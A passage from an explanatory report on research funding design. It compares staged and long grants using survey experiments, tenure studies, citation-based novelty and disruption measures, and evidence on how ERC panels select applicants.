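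The calculation assumes that good projects are interchangeable, which is hard to believe of research. Suppose reviewers renew 90 per cent of ordinary good projects but only half of the few very original ones. The foundation would still finish about three good projects instead of two, but it would finish about 15 per cent fewer very original ones than if it had promised everyone three years. If most of the value of research comes from the very original projects, staging could be the worse policy even if it produced more successes.

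### How early to hold the review

The same algebra works for any first stage. If the first stage costs *X*, the rest costs *Y* and a share *g* of projects are good, staging wins when

*s* > *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*, where *k* = *X* / (*X* + (1 − *g*)*Y*)

An earlier review makes *X* smaller, so reviewers do not need to be as accurate. In the foundation's case, *k* is 0.2 for a review after six months, 0.385 after a year and 0.714 after two years. If reviewers keep a quarter of bad projects, they must keep 40 per cent of good ones at six months, 54 per cent at one year and 79 per cent at two.

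But reviewers will usually know less at six months. If they kept 75 per cent of good projects and 40 per cent of bad ones then, the $3 million would buy 2.7 good projects, more than with full grants but fewer than the 3.1 from the more accurate review at one year. The best spacing for Ricón's milestones therefore depends on how quickly the evidence improves, which a funder has to judge field by field.

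Some public funders already award grants in stages. According to NSF (2026), the X-Labs programme gives independent research teams up to $1.5 million for nine months. Teams that pass a review get $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and another review decides whether they get a second term on the same scale. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, says in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) that the first phase is meant to take the agency "from disbelief to doubt".

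The first phase makes up at most 7 per cent of a team's total cost by the end of its first large award. If one team in five were good, *k* would be less than 0.09, and staging would be worthwhile even if the review kept 55 per cent of good teams and 50 per cent of bad ones. There are no results yet, because the first phase was due to begin in December 2026 and the first review in July 2027.

NSF pays X-Labs teams when they reach agreed milestones, but it lets them renegotiate the milestones and says it will reward major progress even if a team misses some. NIH's phased awards are stricter. According to NIH's *Milestone Driven Awards*, a project that misses its milestone loses its funding. A strict rule is simpler to apply, but it gives applicants a reason to propose milestones they are sure to reach.

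### Costs and reactions outside the calculation

This example leaves out the cost of the foundation's review. Staging would keep its advantage here as long as the review cost less than $94,000 per project, so a single review is unlikely to change the result. Frequent reviews might, especially if researchers spend much of each year preparing for the next one.

The calculation also assumes that researchers propose the same projects whether or not a review is coming. If the prospect of a review discouraged enough ambitious work to reduce the share of good projects from 20 to 12 per cent, the foundation would do no better than with full grants. Researchers might also exaggerate their progress, as entrepreneurs sometimes do to secure their next round of funding. If that led reviewers to keep half of the bad projects instead of a quarter, the number of good projects finished would fall from 3.1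 to 2.5.

The funder may want the researcher to take risks early. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that a flexible investor gains from a first stage that clearly fails or clearly succeeds, and may push an entrepreneur to take more early risk than the entrepreneur would like. But a researcher whose salary depends on the review has good reason to prefer a first stage that can't clearly fail. How a staged grant affects risk-taking will depend partly on whether the funder or the researcher designs the first year.

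A project can also pass its review and still lose its funding because the funder has run short of money or changed its priorities. In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2016), investors fund less innovative firms from the start if they expect money to be scarce later. Paying more up front would protect the project, but the funder would give up much of its right to stop. A funder can reduce this risk by setting aside money for renewals when it makes the first grants. The foundation with the good review would have to reserve an average of $76,000 for every project it starts.

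## The case that duration by itself changes little

The arguments for long grants and for staged ones both assume that researchers choose their work partly based on how long the money will last. If length has little effect on that choice, longer grants won't make research much bolder. The best evidence for this view comes from Myers and Tham, whose survey of American professors included two experiments with hypothetical grants.

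### What professors would do with more time

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at large American research universities. Only about 3 per cent completed the survey, but their grant and publication records were much like those of the professors who didn't. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the rewards and reminders they sent, which helped them correct for differences between people who answer surveys readily and people who don't. The 4,175 professors in the final sample worked in every major field, including the humanities.

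In the first experiment, each professor imagined suddenly receiving one grant to spend on any research they liked. The grant had a randomly chosen value, one of five sums between $100,000 and $2 million, and a randomly chosen length of two to ten years, with no extensions. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

The table converts Myers and Tham's estimates into the effect of doubling a grant's length, its total or both, in percentage points.

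| Change | Professors choosing it | Length doubled, same total | Total doubled, same length | Both doubled, same yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 | −5.6 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

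Professors with longer grants cared less about speed, and this is the only effect of length that is clearly different from zero. The effect on choosing riskier projects is less than one point. Allowing for sampling error, the effect of doubling the length might be anywhere from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of as much as 3.

Even when the yearly budget stays the same, as in the last column, doubling a grant's length adds only 2 points to the 53 per cent who chose riskier projects. Going from three years to five would add about 1.5 points.

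Myers and Tham apply their estimates to an award that NIH introduced in 2015, which was about 30 per cent longer than an R01 and 15 per cent smaller. Holding this award instead of an R01 would change a professor's chance of choosing any given strategy by about one percentage point. They estimate that realistic changes in grant design, of 15 to 30 per cent, would have an effect of one or two percentage points.

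Professors with larger grants leaned towards expanding what they were already doing and away from new directions, though the move away from new directions is a shaky result because it doesn't survive a correction for testing ten effects at once. The pattern was unexpected, since earlier research had found that drug companies with a cash windfall try more novel drugs. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need things that are hard to find quickly, such as the right postdoc, so a professor can explore with a small sum but has to put a large one into work already under way.

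The design could miss some real changes. A professor who would take a modest risk with a two-year grant and a much bigger one with a ten-year grant would choose the same option both times. And because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, a longer grant that encouraged all five equally would appear to have no effect.

### Longer grants and tenure

Tenured and untenured professors responded differently to longer grants. Tenure is the permanent job security that American universities give academics who pass a review after several years' probation, and 59 per cent of the sample had it. When a grant was 2.7 times longer, say eight years instead of three, the chance of choosing riskier projects rose by about 10 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Since the average effect was close to zero, this implies a rise of roughly 5 points for tenured professors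 and a similar fall for the others. The fall may not be real, but there is no sign that longer grants led untenured professors to choose riskier projects.

Myers and Tham conclude that job security and longer grants each have a greater effect on researchers who also have the other. A likely reason is that researchers plan for the nearest deadline. An assistant professor three years from a tenure decision needs results by then, whether the grant ends in year three or year ten. The tenure review has the same effect as a strict early review in the two-method example, and a longer grant doesn't remove it. A tenured professor has no such review, so the end of the grant may well be the nearest deadline.

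This would also fit the favourable results for HHMI's investigators, most of whom probably had tenure or were clearly on course for it. But Myers and Tham couldn't randomly assign tenure. Tenured professors also tend to have more established reputations and more money from other sources, and either might explain the difference.

### What happens to research after tenure

If job security makes researchers bolder, their work should change once they get tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares papers from the five years before and the five years after tenure for 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received it between 2012 and 2015.

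About two-thirds of the researchers took up at least one new topic after tenure and about a third dropped an old one, though almost all continued some of their earlier work. Their papers also became more novel, meaning they drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research. But they produced fewer hits, defined as papers in the most-cited 5 per cent for their field and year, and their most-cited paper tended to come before tenure.

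Exploration doesn't seem to be what lowered the hit rate after tenure, although more novelty and fewer hits is roughly what one would expect if researchers had started taking more risks. Among the 5,000 or so who started a new line of work, papers on the new topics were more likely to be hits than later papers on the old ones. Part of the fall may have nothing to do with tenure. Universities give tenure to people with recent successes, and since some of those successes were lucky, hit rates would probably have dropped afterwards anyway.

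Luck of that kind can't explain the rise in novelty, but the rise was gradual, with no obvious break in the year of tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues describe it as a correlation. The number of papers did change sharply, climbing until about the year before tenure and then levelling off or falling, however long ago the academics had finished their doctorates. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe or to American government laboratories showed no such break. The study is therefore good evidence that a job review affects how much people publish, but weaker evidence that job security makes them more adventurous.

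Tenure also protects a professor's salary but doesn't pay for a laboratory. Publication rates fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, political science and sociology, but not in the ten other disciplines, most of which rely on labs. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding may keep lab scientists productive. A tenured biologist still has to win the next grant to keep the team together, and longer grants probably make the most difference to professors in that position.

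### The price of an extra year

In their second experiment, Myers and Tham asked professors how much grant money they would give up for more time. Professors considered two grants from an anonymous donor. The first lasted two to five years and had a stated value. The second lasted six to ten years, and professors named the value that would make it equally attractive. On average, the first grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors wanted $607,000 over eight years to match it. They would therefore give up $175,000 for another 4.5 years, or just under $39,000 for each extra year.

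To estimate the trade-off more exactly, Myers and Tham assume that a grant's value to a researcher is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ)

where *A* and *D* are again the total and the duration, and γ is the weight on money, between 0 and 1. Their estimate of γ is 0.77, so a 1 per cent rise in the total is worth 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 times as much as a 1 per cent rise in duration. If the grant gets a year longer, the total that leaves the researcher equally happy is

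*A* × (*D* / (*D* + 1))^((1 − γ)/γ)

For a grant of $782,000 over 3.5 years, this is a cut of 7.3 per cent, or about $57,000. Without the tenth of professors most willing to give up money for time, the price of an extra year drops to $34,000. Myers and Tham summarise their results by saying that an extra year is worth about $50,000 to the average researcher, and that a 1 per cent rise in money is worth nearly four times as much as a 1 per cent rise in duration.

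The price is low partly because the donor was offering all the money at once, so the length of the grant is only the time the professor has to spend it. Someone with $782,000 and eight years could still spend it all in three. The experiment therefore measures the value of being free to spend money later, whereas people who campaign for longer grants mostly want more years of funding.

The professors also had, on average, $431,000 of other research money guaranteed over the next five years, and they expected to raise another $549,000. People with no other funds might pay more for extra grant time, and Myers and Tham found that professors who had more trouble raising money valued time more.

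### Who applies for a longer grant

Professors differed in how much money they would give up for a longer grant. Myers and Tham sorted them into five groups by traits that should affect how they weigh time against money, such as age and the cost of their research. The group that should have cared most about time would give up about $71,000 for an extra year, while the group that should have cared least would give up about $44,000. A funder that offers more time and less money will therefore attract different people. Myers and Tham conclude that this selection effect is probably more important than any change in how the winners do their research.

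Professors who were more averse to risk put more weight on a grant's length, as did those whose research was cheap. A funder that offers longer, smaller grants in the hope of getting bold work could therefore attract more cautious applicants.

Reactions to the NIH award were similarly mixed. Some researchers were happy to give up money for stability and the freedom to change direction, while others feared that labs would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham show that the treatment effect is probably small, at least for professors. But they measured preferences rather than applications, so the size of the selection effect in a real competition remains a guess.

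### Why scientists told NSF something different

Scientists seem much keener on longer grants when a funder asks them directly. In 2002 NSF surveyed the researchers who had won its grants the year before, and about nine in ten replied. In its summary, *Report on Efficiency of Grant Size and Duration* (Ballou, Mishkind and colleagues, 2002) gives the share who expected more funding or time to help them pursue high-risk ideas as 96 per cent. This appears to be a mistake, because the full results give 96 per cent for "innovative ideas" and 85 per cent for high-risk ideas. Both figures exclude people who hadn't named an amount of extra money or time that they needed. Among all respondents, 76 per cent expected help with high-risk ideas.

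The two surveys used different questions, which may explain why even the 76 per cent figure is so far from an effect of less than one point. In the questionnaire reprinted in the National Science Foundation's *Research Methodology*, researchers first stated how many more years and how much more money they needed. They then answered whether "this additional funding and/or duration" would help with each of 18 things. On average they wanted three more years and $1.15 million, so anyone who said yes may have been thinking of the money. They could also say yes to every item, and among those who had named an amount, a majority expected a benefit on 17 of the 18.

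Myers and Tham let respondents choose only two of five options, and 53 per cent of the professors still chose riskier projects. Both surveys therefore suggest that most scientists think new money would let them take more risks. Myers and Tham's experiment further suggests that grant length makes little difference to this. NSF's respondents also had a reason to sound enthusiastic, since NSF could give them what they asked for.

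When NSF asked researchers to choose between more funding and longer grants, more of them chose funding. For their own work, 54 per cent thought more funding would have the greatest effect, and 35 per cent thought a longer duration would. If NSF had a bigger budget for their field, 40 per cent would first make awards larger, 36 per cent would make more awards and 24 per cent would make awards longer.

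The written comments support longer grants more strongly. Shapley (2002), in *Ruts in "The Royal Road"*, reports that many researchers said they proposed less risky projects to NSF because they couldn't be sure of getting results in the time allowed. NSF's grants then averaged 2.9 years, and many of the researchers wanted five. Only about half of those invited to comment did, and Shapley calls her own reading of the comments impressionistic, so the comments don't show how common this caution was.

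But the researchers who complain about short grants dropped their risky ideas before they applied, because they had to promise results by a certain date. In Myers and Tham's experiment, the money comes without a proposal, a competition or a promise. They designed it this way to isolate the effect of the grant itself, but if short grants do most of their harm when researchers write proposals, the experiment would not detect that harm.

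### Researchers who live on their grants

The professors in Myers and Tham's survey earned an average of $157,000 a year, of which $25,000 depended on grants. Most of them are still employed when a grant ends, whereas an independent researcher on a one-year grant may have no income when it runs out. The survey included no such researchers, and the shortest grant it offered was two years.

Extrapolating from Myers and Tham's results is risky. Their equation uses the logarithm of grant length, so it predicts the same small effect for lengthening a grant from one year to two as for lengthening it from five to ten. That may be a reasonable approximation between two and ten years, but it would fail if one year were too short to finish a risky project and two years were just enough.

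The survey's difference between tenured and untenured professors could support either of two predictions about independent researchers. Longer grants did not make untenured professors any bolder, and independent researchers have even less security, which suggests that they would spend a longer grant building up a safe record for the next application. But an untenured professor's main deadline is set by the university, and a longer grant doesn't postpone it. An independent researcher's job ends with the grant, so a longer grant postpones the loss of income as well as the end of the project. If the nearest deadline makes people cautious, going from one year to three could matter far more to independent researchers than to the professors in the survey.

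## How studies measure novelty and risk

Myers and Tham asked professors what they would do with a grant. Most studies of research funding look instead at what researchers published, which avoids wishful answers but makes risk harder to measure. A risky project is one that might well fail, but the papers from a finished grant mainly report work that succeeded, and a risky project that succeeded can look just like a safe one. Studies therefore infer risk from features of the papers, such as unusual references or uneven citations, and the choice of feature can determine whether longer grants seem to encourage risk.

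### Novel work that isn't risky

Many studies use novelty as a stand-in for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, argue against this, because risk is the chance that a project will fail and novelty is how far it departs from earlier work. Marshall and Warren's 1984 proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was novel, contradicting decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours acquire blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few scientists followed it up for over a decade. By then, follow-up work might no longer have counted as novel, though it could still easily have failed.

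A project can fail because the idea is wrong, the lab is unable to do the experiment, a rival publishes first, or other scientists ignore the result. The race in the late 1970s to make insulin with recombinant DNA carried little scientific risk, but the technical problems were serious and the competition was intense.

The distinction between novelty and risk affects how to interpret the evidence on grants. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) point out in *The geography of novel and atypical research* that a study of ERC grants treats novelty as one dimension of risk-taking. Yet in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on NIH grants, novel work was more likely than other work to win renewal, and risky work was less likely.

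### New and unusual combinations

The best-known measures of novelty use a paper's reference list and treat each journal as a body of knowledge. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, look for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They give a new pair more weight if the two journals have little in common, judged by comparing how often papers in the previous three years cited each alongside other journals.

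Suppose papers have cited journal 1 three times alongside journal 3, never alongside journal 4 and five times alongside journal 5. For journal 2, the counts are six, two and three. The similarity of the two journals is the cosine of these lists:

(3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 / 40.8 = 0.81

The first paper to cite journals 1 and 2 together scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for the pair. If no other journal had been cited alongside both, the pair would score 1. A paper's novelty score is the sum of the scores for all its new pairs.

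Wang and colleagues illustrate their measure of novelty with a 2004 paper on a microscope that scans a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and scans the next layer. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and each joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The new pairs gave the paper a score of 8.99 out of a possible 9, which put it in the most novel 1 per cent of its field.

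Among research articles published in 2001, 89 per cent contained no new pair and so scored zero. Wang and colleagues compared these with the most novel 1 per cent of papers in each field. After 14 years, the highly novel papers' odds of being in the most-cited tenth were 17 per cent higher, as were their odds of being in the least-cited tenth. This is good evidence that very novel work has less certain results, but the difference is modest. Highly novel papers were also less likely than others to be top-cited in their first few years, so a funder that judged them at the end of a three-year grant would tend to underrate them.

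The score counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years. This excludes trivial combinations, but also any others that failed to catch on.

Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, look for rare pairs of journals as well as new ones. They compare how often papers cite two journals together with how often this would happen if references were shuffled at random:

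*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If papers cite two journals together 50 times, and shuffling the citations would produce 80 such pairings on average with a standard deviation of 10, the pair's *z* is −3. A paper's novelty is measured by the 10th percentile of its *z*-scores, so that a single unusual pair doesn't decide the result. The median measures how conventional the paper is. About 41 per cent of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a 10th percentile below zero, so this measure picks out many more papers than a search for new pairs does. Papers that combined very conventional references with a few unusual ones were twice as likely as others to be highly cited.

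Text-based measures don't use a paper's references. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a method that searches titles and abstracts for words, phrases and combinations that no earlier paper had used. Another uses a language model to compare a paper's text with all earlier papers. These methods identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than citation-based measures did. This suggests that they are good at finding new ideas that succeeded, but it doesn't show that they can find risky ones.

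### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether a paper replaced the work it built on. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the focal paper (*a*), those that cite it together with at least one of its references (*b*), and those that cite only its references (*c*):

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it with its references and 20 cite only its references, then

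*D* = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4

The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody cites the predecessors any more.

The score depends heavily on how often the paper's references are cited. If 300 later papers cited only the references instead of 20, *D* would fall to 40/380, or about 0.11, even though citations to the focal paper had not changed. Small citation counts also cause problems. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that a paper with only three later papers to count can score 0.33 if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them. A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

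Larrègue and Gingras also checked the country scores behind a widely reported article in *Science*. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their papers, compared with 34.3 per cent for India and 26.9 per cent for China. They suspect that the index reflects the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local references. Either explanation seems much likelier than Iraq producing an unusual number of breakthroughs.

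The index works better for famous papers. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used a survey in which 20 scientists nominated papers that had either disrupted or consolidated their fields. Given one paper of each kind, the index would rank the disruptive one higher 83 per cent of the time. But most papers from a grant have few citations, and the score is much less reliable for them.

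### Papers that are novel or disruptive, but not both

Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that those citing more unusual combinations of journals tended to be less disruptive. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers is an extreme case. Its seven references were to mainstream logic and mathematics, so it counts as conventional by the journal-pair measure, but its disruption score is high, at 0.71.

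The same pattern appeared in 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. Versions with more unusual references were less disruptive. Some of this may be mechanical, because authors often add references when they revise. One paper went from 11 references to 47, which gives later authors many more chances to cite one of them.

Li and colleagues also found that the most novel papers tended to get a short burst of attention, while the most disruptive were more likely to get little attention for years and then a surge of citations. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers start slowly, but they compared papers that made new combinations with papers that made none, whereas Li and colleagues compared papers that made unusual combinations with disruptive papers. Both findings could hold if novel papers gain citations more slowly than ordinary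 work but faster than disruptive work.

A change in grant length could raise novelty and lower disruption at the same time, so an evaluator who measured only novelty would disagree with one who measured only disruption about whether the change had worked.

### Whether disruption is declining

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The finding was cited in congressional hearings and science policy documents, but the later debate over it shows how fragile the disruption index can be.

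Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. There were 972,161 of these in the 2023 data, or 4.3 per cent of all papers. They alone would add 0.043 to the average score, which is only about 0.040, so a small change in their number can create a trend. Without them, the decline almost disappears for papers and is much smaller for patents. Holst and colleagues also examined 100 papers that another database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some. In their view, the apparent decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

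*Nature* published a version of this critique in August 2026, with a reply. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) object in a longer response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that a fifth of the works they could classify in the SciSciNet sample were not research. The sample included editorials, obituaries and 24 Curious George picture books. Web of Science, the database they had used themselves, held 48 of the 100 papers and had recorded references for 45 of those. When they excluded every SciSciNet paper without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

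The two sides disagree partly because Holst and colleagues use average scores and this last result uses ranks. Most scores are so close to zero that, in Li and colleagues' data, anything above 0.02 is in the top 5 per cent, so a tiny fall in score can be a large fall in rank. But the fall in the score itself was not tiny (0.082) when Park and colleagues applied their critics' statistical model to the Web of Science data.

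*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, and a large majority report a decline. Three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the disputed 2023 paper, and the five searched among works that cite that paper or one of three others on disruption. Many of the studies also share the same databases and use some version of the same index, so they provide far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. The studies that don't use citation data are more helpful, but most concern patents, products such as cars and phones, or art. The decline also has exceptions, including AI research after 2014.

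Longer reference lists could also lower disruption scores without any change in the research. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026) describes a reanalysis by Alexander Petersen and colleagues that tried to correct for growth in citations. The reanalysis found that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues reply that Petersen's team studied the period from 1995 to 2015, which came after the steepest fall.

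The index probably fell, by an uncertain amount, but this is weak evidence that scientists became less willing to take risks. The dispute matters less for research on grants because those studies can compare papers from the same field and year. Missing references and differences in the length of reference lists can still distort those comparisons.

### Measuring the risk of a grant

Azoulay and Greenblatt measure the risk of a whole grant using the papers that acknowledge it. Several of their measures use pairs of keywords from a standard medical list. Professional indexers assign about 12 of these keywords to each paper.

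| Measure | How Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate it |
|---|---|
| Extreme tails | gap between the highest and lowest citation percentiles among the grant's papers |
| Disruption | percentile of the grant's most disruptive paper |
| Pivoting | share of keyword pairs that are new to the researcher's own work of the past five years |
| Standing out | share of keyword pairs that no other researcher funded through the same NIH panel that year used in a proposal summary |
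| Novelty, as a contrast | share of keyword pairs that first appeared in the biomedical literature within the past three years |

The gap between a grant's best and worst papers can indicate risk, since risky work should produce both hits and flops, but the gap also grows with the number of papers. If a grant's *n* papers were a random draw from all papers, the expected gap would be (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the full range, or 33 percentile points for two papers and 78 for eight. A lab could therefore appear to take more risks only because it publishes more. Azoulay and Greenblatt repeat their analysis with controls for the number of papers and still find a penalty for risk, though it is sometimes smaller.

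Measures of pivoting, or how far scientists move from their earlier topics, account for the fact that the same project can be routine for one scientist and risky for another. Some evidence suggests that these measures capture real risk. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study in which the impact of researchers' work fell steeply the further they pivoted. Measures of how much a researcher stands out from others are harder to interpret, since a researcher may be alone on a topic because it is daring or because nobody else thinks it matters.

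### Projects that leave no paper

All of these measures need at least one publication. A project that failed so badly that nobody wrote it up has no references, no keywords and no citations, so it drops out of the data. Suppose researchers start 100 risky projects and 100 safe ones, with these results:

| | Risky projects | Safe projects |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | 70 | 5 |
| Ordinary paper | 20 | 90 |
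| Highly cited paper | 10 | 5 |
| Highly cited, as a share of projects | 10% | 5% |
| Highly cited, as a share of papers | 33% | 5% |

Risky projects here are twice as likely as safe ones to produce a highly cited paper. Someone who saw only the papers would think risky projects were more than six times as likely to do so, and would miss the 70 failures that made them risky. If longer grants led researchers to take on more such projects, the clearest sign might be a fall in the number of papers, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a lack of effort.

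Azoulay and Greenblatt treat very low citation rates as a sign of failure, but they recognize that a truly failed project is more likely to go unpublished, and they have to leave out grants with no papers. They also can't tell which funding paid for which research. Only about 40 per cent of the papers that researchers published during a grant acknowledged the grant, and some scientists may keep their boldest work away from a funder they expect to dislike it.

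The extreme-tails measure helps a little because it includes weak results that were published. The measures of pivoting and standing out don't depend on citations, so they can detect a bold change of direction even if the resulting paper is obscure. A funder could do better by also counting the projects that produced nothing, since it knows which grants it made.

It is better still to measure proposals, because they are written before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4 per cent. Publication data could not have shown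 this difference, because they leave out rejected projects that nobody carried out.

To remove the blind spot, a study would need the full text of every proposal, funded or not, and a record of what happened to each project, including those that ended without a paper. Having reviewers estimate each project's chance of success at the start would also help, because a study could then check whether longer grants went to projects that reviewers thought less likely to succeed. NIH keeps average review scores but destroys the individual ones to protect reviewers' confidentiality. Many researchers told NSF that they had dropped risky ideas before applying, and even complete records would miss those ideas.

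## Do five-year ERC grants produce riskier research than shorter project grants?

The European Union created the ERC in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-gain research, and its early grants gave researchers five years and about €2 million on average. The most thorough study of those grants found no evidence that they made established scientists' work more novel, and mixed evidence that they did so for younger scientists. It also found that the ERC's panels tended to reject applicants with a record of highly novel work.

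### How the ERC chooses and supervises projects

Expert panels choose ERC grant winners in two stages. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes this process in the ERC's first seven years. Each of 25 panels read 100 to 200 short proposals with CVs and passed a little over a fifth of them to the second stage. Five to eight outside specialists then usually reviewed each full proposal, and the panel interviewed the early-career applicants. About half of the finalists, or slightly more than one in ten applicants, got a grant.

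The ERC reminds panels of its mission but lets them decide how to choose proposals. Panels usually discuss a proposal until they agree. In an interview, one panel member stressed feasibility and said, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'".

Critics think that seeking agreement among reviewers favours safe proposals. In Undark's *Europe's Flawed Race for Scientific Research Funding*, the Italian researcher Francesco Sylos-Labini argues that applicants need almost unanimous support and so can't risk making even a few reviewers sceptical. Suppose six reviewers judge independently, and each has a 95 per cent chance of approving a solid proposal and an 80 per cent chance of approving a bold one. If all six must approve, the solid proposal succeeds 74 per cent of the time and the bold one 26 per cent. If four approvals are enough, the figures rise to nearly 100 and 90 per cent.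 Real panels don't count votes this way, but a stricter demand for agreement puts ideas that divide experts at a greater disadvantage. Competition has also become fiercer. *ERC starting grants for Sara Chiarrusso and Julius Huijts*, published by Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, reports that a record 4,807 people applied for Starting Grants in 2026 and 421 won one, a success rate below 8.8 per cent.

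It is less clear how much freedom winners have to change course. Sylos-Labini called the grants "completely binding", because grantees had to justify any departure from their planned work. ERC staff replied by quoting their president, who called the monitoring "light and tailor-made", and citing a survey in which 93 per cent of grantees praised the way their grants ran. Requiring grantees to justify changes also doesn't forbid them from making any. In *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), Jean-Julien Aucouturier praises the "extraordinary freedom" of the Starting Grant he used to enter cognitive neuroscience with little background in it, though the ERC chose his testimonial for its own report.

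Researchers with five-year grants also have less than five years before they need to compete for the next one. Under the ERC's 2027 rules, grantees may apply for another main grant only when their current project has less than two years left. To avoid a gap in funding, they have to apply in roughly the first ten months of their fourth year, when any project that needs longer to show results will still look unfinished.

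### Which researchers win

Veugelers and her colleagues studied 10,036 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013. They included every funded application and samples of those that failed at each stage, then used weights to make the data representative. The ERC supplied the data, and Veugelers had sat on its Scientific Council, which sets its strategy.

*Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) counts applicants as having a highly novel record if at least one of their papers from the previous five years was among the most novel 1 per cent in its field, judged by new pairs of journals in its references. About 14 per cent of applicants had such a paper, and 27 per cent had one among the most-cited 1 per cent. The working paper called the first measure risk, but the published version more accurately calls it novelty.

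The raw success rates show no strong penalty for applicants who have written highly novel papers, but Veugelers and colleagues find one when they compare applicants with similar numbers of papers in the same field, country and career stage. The raw figures probably hide the penalty because prolific researchers are more likely both to have written a highly novel paper and to win a grant.

The table converts their estimates into chances of winning, for an applicant whose chance would be 10 per cent without a highly novel or highly cited paper.

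| Papers in the previous five years | All applicants | Early-career | Established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Highly novel and highly cited | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 20% | 21% | 20% |

Having a highly cited paper doubles an applicant's chance of a grant, but applicants who also have a highly novel paper lose about half of that advantage. The penalty for novelty is clearest for early-career applicants. Among established scientists without a highly cited paper, it is too small to distinguish from chance.

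The penalty for novelty was about the same at both stages, although Veugelers and colleagues had expected it to be larger at the first, where busy panels would rely on citation counts and journal rankings. Highly cited researchers with novel records did worse at the first stage, while novel researchers without highly cited papers did worse at the second, when the panel and outside specialists read the full proposals. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career applicants at top institutions were not penalized, perhaps because a well-known host reassured panels.

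These findings don't prove that panels disliked risk. Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they couldn't tell whether researchers with novel records had proposed novel projects. Novel papers also tend to appear in less prestigious journals and gather citations slowly, so panels may have undervalued these applicants' past work without meaning to avoid risk. The penalty was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues used a looser definition of novelty (the top 5 per cent of papers) or counted rare combinations of journals instead of new ones.

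But other studies have had similar results. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, cited by Veugelers and colleagues, reviewers gave lower marks to proposals with more new combinations of keywords. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found that scientists who did novel research were more likely than others to apply to a large Swiss programme, but got lower ratings and fewer grants.

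This limits what a long grant can achieve. Five protected years might well suit a researcher who likes to try unfamiliar combinations of ideas, but they don't help if the panel funds someone else. Extending ERC grants to seven years would not solve that problem.

### What happens after winning or losing

To estimate the effect of the grant itself, Veugelers and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the five years before each application with the five years after, and measured how the chance of having a highly novel paper changed for funded and unfunded applicants:

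effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

Subtracting the earlier difference removes any lasting gap between the groups, such as one caused by selection. The method assumes that without the grant both groups would have changed in the same way.

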